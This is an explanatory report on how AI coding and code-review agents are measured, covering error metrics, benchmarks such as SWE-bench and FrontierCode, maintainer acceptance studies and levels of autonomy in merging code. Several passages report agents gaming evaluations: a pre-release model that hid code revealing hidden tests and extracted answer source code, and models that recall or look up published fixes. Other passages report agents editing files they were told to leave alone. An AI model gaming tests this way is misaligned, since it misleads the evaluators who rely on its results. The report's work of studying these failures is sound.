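# AI coding assistants and AI code reviewers: evidence on their error rates and on how far they can work without human approval

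## How agents write and review code, and how their errors are counted

AI coding tools are programs that use a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, to write, change or check software. A coding assistant suggests or writes code while a person directs each step. A coding agent carries out a programming task over many steps by reading files, editing them and running commands. A review agent examines a proposed code change and reports faults in it. All three need a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and context.

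Agents now write most of the code at some companies. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* that the share of code changes labelled as AI-authored at one mid-sized software firm rose from near zero to about 90% by April 2026. Whether such a firm can also leave code review to agents depends on how often the agents that write and review code make errors, and those error rates depend a good deal on what is counted as an error.

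### The life of a pull request

Suppose an online shop gives 10% off orders of 100 euros or more, but a customer who spent exactly 100 euros complains that no discount appeared. A developer passes the complaint to a coding agent. The agent searches the codebase, the files that make up the program, finds the condition `total > 100`, and changes it to `total >= 100`. It also writes an automated test, a short program that checks that the function reduces the price of a 100-euro order to 90 euros, and then runs all the existing tests. If one fails, the agent reads the error message and tries again.

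Next the agent opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that is reviewed before it joins the shared codebase. Reviewers mostly look at the diff, the lines that the change adds, removes or alters. In this case the diff is one altered line and a few lines of new test code. The company's servers run the tests again, and a review agent may post comments. A maintainer, a person responsible for the codebase who decides what goes into it, then reads the diff and merges the pull request (accepts it into the shared codebase), asks for changes or rejects it.

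Merged code goes through further steps before customers run it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) describes a typical route at that company. After peer review and tests, a change reaches production in stages, starting with a small trial, while engineers watch the logs and are ready to roll it back.

Suppose the refund code, in a different file, contains its own copy of the old rule. After the fix, a customer pays 90 euros for a 100-euro order, sends it back and receives 100 euros. Every test passes, because nobody wrote a test for buying and then returning the same order. The diff looks correct, because the faulty line is in a file that the change didn't touch, so a reviewer can find the defect only by looking beyond the diff.

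### Degrees of autonomy

The same fix could be made with much more or much less human attention. At the lowest degree of autonomy, suggestion, the tool proposes the new condition and the developer types or accepts it. A supervised agent edits the files itself while the developer follows the session and permits or refuses individual actions. Under human approval, the agent works alone up to the pull request, and a person must accept the change before it is merged. Under autonomous merging, the change is merged without any person reviewing or approving it.

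Published scales define the levels slightly differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from an operator who does the planning to an observer who can only shut the agent off in an emergency. At the level just below the observer, the user approves consequential actions, and the paper lists preventing "meaningless approvals" as an open problem. *Soei* (2026) proposes a scale for coding agents that runs from suggesting code to merging and deploying it within a policy that a person has set. An agent would earn each level separately for each class of task and lose it automatically when its results got worse.

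In commercial products, a setting can be the only difference between the two highest degrees. GitHub, which hosts codebases and handles their pull requests, offers a review agent in its Copilot tools. By default, the agent leaves comments that do not count toward the approvals a codebase requires. Since 1 September 2026, teams have been able to let it give approvals that do count, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). If a team requires only one approval, turning on this setting can mean that no human has to approve. For pull requests that Copilot wrote, GitHub does not count the approval of the developer who requested the work, so another reviewer has to approve.

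Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, does not let its review agent decide whether to approve code. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* calls approval "still a human call". The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare lets its system approve clean changes and block those with a critical fault, according to its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). A person can overrule the system by commenting "break glass", which engineers did on 0.6% of pull requests in the first month. Cloudflare says the system does not replace human review.

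Meta merges some changes without human review. Its system, RADAR, puts a change from an automated source through fixed rules, then a machine-learned estimate of risk, then a review agent that must report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and no sign of danger. Simple mechanical rewrites that Meta has vetted in advance skip the last two checks. If a change passes, Meta waits for a while so that a person can still object, then merges it. RADAR excludes whole areas of code, including anything covered by SOX, the US law on financial reporting. This fits the rule of thumb in *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) that how much review a change needs depends mostly on the damage it would do if it broke. A discount rule in a shop that takes real payments needs much more checking than identical code in a hobby project.

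### The review agent's loop

A review agent works in a loop in which the model requests an action, the harness performs it and returns the result, and the model requests the next one. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) logged these steps in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* for ten models on a benchmark of past pull requests, each with a human-confirmed bug. The models usually began with git, the program that keeps the history of a codebase, mostly to display the diff, and then inspected the code at length. Over whole runs, 39% of turns opened a file, 36% searched the codebase or listed its contents, and only 8% ran any code.

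For the discount fix, searching for other uses of the number 100 or the word "discount" would probably turn up the refund code, and running a purchase and then a refund would prove the fault. Most early review tools could do neither, because they gave the model only the diff and perhaps a few surrounding lines. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that when OpenAI gave GPT-5 access to the whole codebase and let it execute code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

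The model then drafts findings, and much of the engineering goes into discarding some of them. In *OpenCodeReview*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba describe a reviewer they built in which fixed rules choose the files, a separate sub-agent examines each file, and a final filter sees only the diff and deletes any comment that the diff contradicts. They withhold the earlier exploration from the filter because a model that criticises its own reasoning tends to repeat its own mistakes. A correct comment about the refund code should survive because nothing in the diff contradicts it, but an invented comment about a distant file could survive for the same reason. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a more demanding filter, which checks each candidate fault against the actual behaviour of the code after several agents have looked for different classes of fault in parallel.

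The remaining findings are stripped of duplicates and ranked by severity, and the agent posts them as comments on the relevant lines. Review time and cost vary widely. Anthropic says its reviews take 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25 each on average. Cloudflare's take a median of 3 minutes 39 seconds and cost $1.19 on average. They produce only about 1.2 findings each, because Cloudflare deliberately keeps the number low with long instructions on what not to report.

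### Recall, precision and false alarms

In a hypothetical example, a review agent checks 100 pull requests that contain a total of 40 defects, and it posts 50 findings. Thirty of them each identify a different defect, and the other 20 report defects that don't exist.

| | Real defect | No defect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent posts a finding | 30 found | 20 false alarms |
| Agent posts nothing | 10 missed | no natural count |

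If code contains 40 real defects and an AI reviewer reports 50 findings, 30 of which are real defects, its recall and precision can be calculated. Recall is the share of real defects that the reviewer finds, which is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Precision is the share of its findings that are real defects, which is 30 out of 50, or 60%. A human reviewer may still catch some of the ten defects the AI missed. Any that pass review and reach the shared codebase are called escaped defects. If the human misses 60% of defects, six should escape (40 × 0.25 × 0.6), but only if the human and the AI miss defects independently of each other.

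A "false positive rate", the standard measure in medical testing, means little here because of the empty cell in the table. That rate divides false alarms by all the cases with nothing wrong, and a pull request has no obvious unit for such cases. Counting lines of code can make a useless reviewer look accurate. In the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, the median pull request changed 189 lines, and Claude Opus 5, the strongest reviewer they tested, posted about six findings per review. If a reviewer posted six findings on such a change and all were wrong, it would have wrongly flagged 6 of 189 lines, a false positive rate of about 3%. Its seller could truthfully advertise 97% accuracy on correct lines, even though its precision would be zero. It is more sensible to divide by findings, because developers spend their time on them.

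Recall is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the defects in real code. Yang and colleagues use one known bug per pull request and measure recall@k, the share of pull requests in which that bug appears among the agent's top k findings. The agent's other findings may be false alarms or real bugs that no human noticed, so the same data can't be used to calculate precision.

Measuring precision properly requires someone competent to judge every finding, but many teams instead count the comments that led to a code change. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) reasonably labels such comments "addressed". OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) uses "precision" for the share of a review bot's suggestions that developers incorporated, and it scores a pull request with no suggestions as perfect. That definition counts a harmless renaming as a success if the author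 accepts it and a correct warning as a failure if the author ignores it. Trębacz and colleagues report that 52.7% of their reviewer's comments at OpenAI were followed by code changes. This figure shows that developers found many comments worth acting on, but it does not measure precision as defined in the table.

How much precision a reviewer needs depends on what its mistakes cost. Trębacz and colleagues propose posting the findings that maximise

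$$p \times S - V - (1 - p) \times F$$

where *p* is the chance that the finding is correct, *S* the cost that a correct finding saves, *V* the cost of having a person verify it and *F* the damage from a false alarm. Say verification takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 15 in distraction and lost trust. A bug that would cost an hour later on is then worth reporting only if *p* exceeds one third. For a bug that would cost a full eight-hour day, about 5% is enough. This is an argument for different thresholds for different severities, and it also means that a single precision figure for a whole reviewer can hide a sensible policy or a poor one.

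### Failed tests, rejections, reverts and outages

Coding agents' errors are hard to count because people use "error" for quite different events. The agent's first attempt at the discount fix may fail a test, and the agent may repair it within a minute, before it affects anyone. A maintainer may reject a correct fix because a colleague has already made the same one, or because the rule belongs in one central place. Counts of reverts, which undo merged changes, can miss real mistakes. When the team discovers the refund problem, it may well keep the discount fix and repair the refund code in a new pull request, which leaves no revert in the records. A few refunds that are 10 euros too high are also unlikely to be recorded as a production outage.

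So the discount fix can contain a defect that costs money and still add nothing to the counts of failed tests, rejections, reverts or outages. These counts also need different denominators. Test failures are naturally measured as a share of attempts and rejections as a share of pull requests, while reverts and outages only make sense as shares of merged changes.

Adams and colleagues report that changes reviewed by RADAR at Meta had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents, so the size of the apparent advantage depends heavily on which measure is used. Neither ratio isolates the review agent's skill, because RADAR selects changes for their low risk, and Adams and colleagues do not claim a causal effect.

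### Kinds of evidence

Benchmarks give every model the same tasks with known answers, so they are the best way to compare models. Each result applies only to one model in one harness at one date. Li and colleagues used a score that combines recall and precision, and measured 25.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 in their own harness and 11.6% for the same model in Anthropic's Claude Code. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the best recall rose by half from the February 2026 models to the July 2026 models. The same agents did much worse on two large private codebases, so a benchmark score is a poor predictor of how well an agent will do at any particular company.

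A controlled experiment randomly assigns people or tasks to different conditions. For example, a random half of a group of reviewers might see a review agent's comments while the other half does not. Any difference in results beyond what chance would explain can then be attributed to the conditions. The drawback is that these experiments usually involve small groups and short, artificial tasks.

Company records cover code with real consequences, but nobody assigned the changes at random. A study by He and colleagues reduces this problem by comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, for 802 developers over 28 months. The developers still chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools. Some company data come from firms that sell review products, and Osmani advises reading these with the sellers' interest in mind. Public repositories show which pull requests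 maintainers reject and which comments authors follow, but rarely what happened in production.

Incident reports can show that a failure is possible and how it happened, but readers can't calculate a failure rate from them because hardly anyone publishes how many similar changes caused no failure.

Surveys can show whether developers understood the code they approved, which logs do not record. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who found it more demanding to monitor coding agents also agreed more strongly that they approved code they did not fully understand. A company's records would list each of those approvals as an ordinary human approval. The developers could not have reported how many of the changes had defects, since they had not fully understood the code.

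## Tests of code writing: passing tests and being fit to merge

Since 2024, AI companies have reported their new models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best agents therefore failed about 19% of the tasks, but their true error rate could be much lower or much higher, because the benchmark's tests reject some correct code and accept some code that a maintainer would send back.

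### How SWE-bench scores a patch

Each task starts from a GitHub issue (a bug report or request) about one of 12 open-source Python projects. A developer has already resolved the issue with a pull request. The agent gets the issue's text and the codebase as it stood before that pull request, and produces a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.

The benchmark then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the agent never saw. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the patch fixes the issue. The second group passes on the old code and should still pass afterward, which guards against a patch that breaks something else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

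If the online shop's discount fix were a SWE-bench task, the first group would probably contain a test with a 100-euro order, and the second might check that a 50-euro order still costs 50 euros. The agent's one-line patch would get full credit even though customers could still claim 10 euros too much in refunds. The hidden tests come from the original pull request, so they mostly check the cases its developer thought of.

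Some tasks in the first version of SWE-bench, from 2023, were unfair to the agents. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, three engineers to a task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

### Faulty tasks and remembered answers

When progress on the benchmark slowed, OpenAI checked whether faulty tasks were causing the remaining failures. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the task description didn't mention. For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description doesn't mention that name, so a correct fix fails if its function is called anything else.

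The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that OpenAI picked out because a strong model found them hard. It amounts to 82 faulty tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500, but these could account for most of the top-scoring model's failures. With a score of 80.9%, that model fails about 95 tasks. If those include all 82 faulty ones, it fails only about 13 of the other 418, an error rate of 3%.

That calculation probably understates the error rate, because models can pass a faulty task if they have memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new parameter that the task description does not clearly specify, yet the model's written reasoning included the parameter's name and the software release that introduced it. If the top model also passed 31 of the 82 faulty tasks, it must have failed about 44 of the sound ones,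 an error rate of about 11%.

Models probably also scored higher on the sound tasks because they remembered some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about SWE-bench Verified, and each could reproduce an original fix or the exact wording of a task for at least some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of models, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* results page "Flawed".

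SWE-bench Pro was designed to avoid both problems. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, human experts rewrote each issue to include the requirements an agent would need. The public tasks come from projects whose licences make AI companies less likely to train on their code. Early top scores were around 23%, while the same class of models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

Scores on the 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decision, counting 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and counted 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

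If 30% of the tasks are broken, about 512 of the 731 are sound. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, so at least 75 of them must have been on broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark, and the agents did so in only 4.1%.

Other passes may have come from copying. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models took solutions from the projects' recorded history. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* notes that the company changed the dataset of a related benchmark in July 2026 after models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 began to look up the published fixes.

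The failure rate on either benchmark is a poor estimate of how often an agent writes faulty code. Overly strict tests make the rate too high, while weak tests and remembered answers make it too low, and nobody has measured how far these errors cancel out. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable because every model attempts the same faulty tasks, but a model that has seen more of the answers still has an unfair advantage.

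A company can avoid most of the memory problem by testing agents on its own private code. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes such a test, using 65 of the data company's merged pull requests. Snowflake's own agent, running Claude Opus 5, solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once in three tries. That figure overstates how well the agent would do in daily work, where there are no hidden tests to show which of three patches to keep. When each try is counted separately, changes to Java code alone passed 80% of the time and changes that spanned Java and C++ passed 55% of the time.

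### What maintainers would merge

All these scores depend on tests. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of whether the people in charge of the code would accept patches that had passed the tests. Four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

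A maintainer either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They could not run the project's usual automated checks, but they knew the patches had passed a set of tests. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the agents' patches easier to accept.

Maintainers' decisions are partly a matter of taste, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had actually merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted score is

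$$\frac{34\%}{68\%} = 50\%$$

This means reviewers accepted the model's patches half as often as merged human code in the same review. The model's actual chance of acceptance is 34%.

The baseline is uncertain because it rests on 47 patches. By the usual formula for sampling error, the true human rate could be from about 55% to 81%. Across that range, the adjusted score in the example would fall from 62% to 42%. METR's reported margins of error do not include this uncertainty. Some maintainers may also have recognised the human patches from their own project's history, which would have raised the baseline and made the agents look worse.

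The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the automated tests after the adjustment, and 35 points below without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one pytest maintainer took part in the study, so we can't tell whether the gap there reflects the project's standards or that person's.

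The maintainers could refuse a patch for three reasons: it did not properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Each reason accounted for some refusals, in proportions that varied by model. Claude Opus 4 got hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. Because some patches were refused only for quality, "half would be refused" overstates how often these agents wrote code that didn't work, and a company may be happy to merge a clumsy but correct patch.

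The gap also remained under a more lenient standard, so fussy reviewing alone does not explain it. In a second analysis, METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being fit to merge. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the agents' scores were still only about half their scores on the automated tests.

METR's assumption that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests is weaker, because OpenAI's audit found many tests that reject correct code. METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and the tests were wrong on only one issue, but it had not chosen these patches at random. The assumption probably did little harm for models from 2024, which failed many sound tasks. It would matter more for a model whose remaining failures are mostly on faulty tasks.

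METR notes that each agent had a single attempt and got no feedback, while human developers usually revise a pull request after a reviewer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, and it does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review. The study used one harness and old issues. Its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and no known study had repeated it with 2026 models by late November 2026.

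It is also unclear whether the gap between test scores and acceptance by maintainers is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counts only models that were the best available at their release. The study is therefore good evidence that the gap was large in 2025, but it provides very little evidence of its size now.

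### A stricter test with 2026 models

The nearest thing to an update comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a benchmark for which more than 20 open-source maintainers built tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. The maintainers also wrote down what they would require of a patch. Some requirements are "blockers", faults for which they would refuse to merge, and a patch with any such fault scores zero. The rest of the score depends on further criteria such as style and the quality of the agent's tests. In June 2026 the best model reached 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50, according to the German trade site Dr. Web's *Schreibt KI wirklich guten Code?*

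Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October with larger tasks and more blockers. These are some of its results, next to the same models' scores on the previous version:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

These are average scores, not the share of patches that a maintainer would accept. But a patch with a fault serious enough for a refusal scores zero, and no patch can score more than 100%, so at least 45.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's patches must have had no such fault.

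Version 2.0 puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. In one kind of task, the instructions describe a bug in one part of the code, and the agent must also find and fix the same bug in a related part, as it would with the shop's refund code. OpenAI counted tasks as broken when hidden tests enforced requirements that the instructions left out, such as a function name, `get_annotation`, that nobody could guess. FrontierCode's requirement is also unstated, but it is fairer because a competent developer could work it out from the codebase, just as a careful developer would look for other copies of the discount rule. Many cases will fall between these two, and their scores will depend on the judgement of the maintainers who wrote the criteria.

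Comparing the 45.5% with METR's results doesn't show how much agents have improved, because FrontierCode's tasks are larger and it applies criteria that maintainers wrote in advance, whereas METR's maintainers read each patch. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in which skills the benchmark rewards. Human code would probably not score 100% either. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the pull request that the project originally merged, and Cognition's checks often found edge cases that the original had handled badly.

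### Time horizons

SWE-bench counts every task equally, whether the fix would take a person five minutes or a whole day. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed a measure that takes length into account, the time horizon. METR, which developed it, pays skilled professionals to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent try each task several times without help and fits a curve for the chance of success at each task length:

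$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that the people it times are new to the code. A task that takes them two hours might take a developer who knows the codebase much less time.

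A 50% success rate is too low for most practical purposes, so METR also gives the horizon at 80%. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR's report as cited in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum comments (tdo, 2025). So GPT-5 failed about one in five tasks that took a person 25 minutes.

Companies would presumably want much better odds before letting an agent merge its own code. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. As a rough illustration, the two figures for GPT-5 imply that *b* is about 0.8, and the same curve gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. Newer models are far better than GPT-5, but their horizons at high reliability will also be a small fraction of the headline figures.

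The failures are also unevenly spread. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore help with only about half of the tasks on which it can fail. A company that knew in advance which tasks its agent always gets right could give it much more freedom on those, but the time horizon doesn't identify them.

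METR scores these tasks automatically, so the problem of fitness to merge returns. In its maintainer study, METR worked out 50% horizons for the same SWE-bench patches in two ways, once from the tests and once from the maintainers' decisions:

| Model | Judged by tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
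| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

These numbers are rough. SWE-bench tasks do not vary much in length, so METR had to extrapolate. It also seems to have used the maintainers' decisions without adjusting for the human baseline. A 50% threshold is demanding when maintainers approved only 68% of human code that had already been merged. Still, the tests gave a longer horizon than the maintainers' decisions did for every model. The horizon also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's is 39 minutes here and more than two hours on METR's own tasks.

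The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, does not find the gap very reassuring for AI sceptics. He thinks even a tenfold gap closes quickly when capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, a model's time horizon would grow from 8 minutes to 50 in roughly 8 to 16 months. This assumes that horizons judged by maintainers grow as fast as those judged by tests, which METR's data are too noisy to confirm.

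### Readings above 16 hours

By early 2026 the best models were solving some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to tell where they would start to fail. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. A figure of 20 or 40 hours from those tasks would show only that the model was too capable for them to measure.

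In June, cheating also complicated METR's (2026) pre-release test of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the agent hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. OpenAI had to approve METR's text before publication, which if anything makes this unflattering result more credible.

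On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, using much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where judgement is needed. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the claim that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. The claim is third-hand and the task length presumably refers to 50% success, so some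 caution is warranted.

Agents do much worse on real work at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The success rate was 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such company data that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. He is right that a benchmark that needs automatic scoring favours tidy tasks, and METR says much the same about its own benchmark. But some of the gap probably comes from how task length is measured. If OpenAI's estimates assume researchers who know the code, a three-hour task at OpenAI could easily take one of METR's newcomers a day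 or more.

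## Tests of maintenance and security

SWE-bench and similar benchmarks test one change at a time, starting from code that people wrote. A company's codebase goes through hundreds of changes, and each one builds on the earlier ones, including their mistakes.

Suppose 1% of an agent's merged changes contain a defect that nobody notices. After 300 changes, the codebase will contain three such defects on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is

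$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

This assumes that defects don't lead to further defects, but they can. If the online shop later adds a discount for members, an agent might copy the rule from the refund code, which still contains `> 100`. A benchmark that gives the agent a clean copy of the developers' code for every task can't detect this.

### Issues that are already fixed

Bug reports often stay open after someone has fixed the bug. An agent that receives such a report should check the code and leave it unchanged. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this, using 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They applied the developers' fix, then gave the agent the original issue. Any change to executable code counted as a failure, but agents could edit tests and documentation.

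The five models changed the code in 35% to 65% of cases, even though the latest entry in the project's history was the fix for the bug. Some agents never tried to reproduce the bug, and others noticed that it was gone but changed the code anyway.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. This table gives the share of cases in which two of the models correctly left the code alone:

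| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The issue's text only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or leave the code alone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

The last instruction backfires when a bug is only partly fixed. Gloaguen and colleagues applied a faulty fix from a weaker model in 150 tasks. GPT-5.4 mini then wrongly left the code alone in 77.3% of cases when it had only the issue's text, and in 93.6% when it had the last instruction. With that instruction, it left the code alone about as often when the bug was still there as when it was gone. The partly fixed tasks were harder than average, so the comparison is a little unfair, but the instruction seems to have made the agent more passive without making it better at telling fixed code from broken code. A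 company that lets agents close bug reports on their own would need some other check on the reports they dismiss.

### Unneeded edits

Even when a change is needed, agents may change more than they have to. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined successful patches by 18 models, 6,728 for SWE-bench Verified and 932 for DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks. They split each patch into blocks of neighbouring lines, undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

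On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers had. Most of the extra edits added tests (61%) or documentation (13%), which many teams would welcome. In the code itself, an average of 11% of a patch's blocks were unneeded, compared with about 20% for DeepSWE. Forgotten debugging code made up only 4% of the unneeded code on SWE-bench Verified, and the agents wrote most of the rest as part of the fix.

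"Unneeded" here means only that the task's tests pass without the block. If the shop's agent had also corrected the refund code, that fix would count as unneeded, because no test covers refunds. By this measure, the developers' own patches contained slightly more unneeded code than the agents' did, a difference of 2.3 points. When Goel and colleagues used a stricter check that also takes the program's behaviour into account, the agents did 4.5 points worse than the developers. But the stricter check uses the developer's patch as its reference, which favours the developers, so it remains unclear who over-edits more.

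More important for a reviewer, 89% of the unneeded blocks changed what the program does, for example by suppressing an error on some inputs. A reviewer therefore can't skip them as harmless, and the task's tests don't check them. Removing them automatically is also risky. Pruning with the tests available to the agent removed 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of all the code it removed was needed, and 11% of the pruned patches no longer solved the task.

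### Edits in the wrong files

Agents also edit files they should leave alone. The evidence on how to prevent this comes from a small pilot, *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (Eun, Lee and colleagues, 2026). An agent built on OpenAI's Codex (the paper does not name the model) did 40 maintenance tasks in one company's codebase. It did each task twice, once from the request alone and once with a "boundary contract". Another agent writes the contract beforehand, listing the files that the coding agent may edit, may only read, must edit or must not touch.

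| Across 40 tasks | Request only | With boundary contract |
|---|---|---|
| Extra edits | 56 | 22 |
| Expected edits missing | 62 | 34 |
| Blocking defects | 52 | 26 |
| Fully acceptable patches | 9 | 18 |

These differences are large, but the pilot covers a single codebase with one run per condition. A language model drafted the assessments of the patches and a person corrected them, and nobody ran the codebase's full test suite. The contract also tells the agent where to look, so limits on editing may explain little of the improvement. Eun and colleagues partly address this by looking at the 21 tasks in which both runs edited at least one of the same files, where extra edits still fell from 29 to 9.

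Even with the contract, 22 of the 40 patches were not fully acceptable. The contract was only advice, so the agent could still edit a protected file. A harness that blocks such edits would be more dependable, but the pilot did not test one.

### Extending the same code round by round

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, had agents write a program from scratch and then keep extending it, over three to eight rounds in total. The agent starts each round with its own code from the round before, a new list of requirements and no memory of earlier conversations. It never sees the tests. One of the 36 problems is a tool for searching source code:

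1. Search Python files for exact text or a text pattern.
2. Support JavaScript and C++ as well.
3. Match code by its structure instead of its text.
4. Add selector rules and automatic fixes.
5. Support Go, Rust and Java.

An agent can pass every test in round 1 with a search written specifically for Python, but it then has to rewrite much of that code in rounds 2 and 5. An agent that keeps the language-specific parts separate from the start only has to add new parts. In one solution, a single function had grown to 117 lines by round 5, with branches for every kind of rule inside one loop.

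None of the 15 models passed every test in every round of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all the tests in 14.8% of the 196 rounds. This measure is strict because later rounds include the tests from earlier ones, so a model that makes a mistake in round 2 and never fixes it also fails rounds 3, 4 and 5. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests in 28.1% of rounds, and all the tests of the core features in 66.8%. Across the models, the pass rate for core features fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end.

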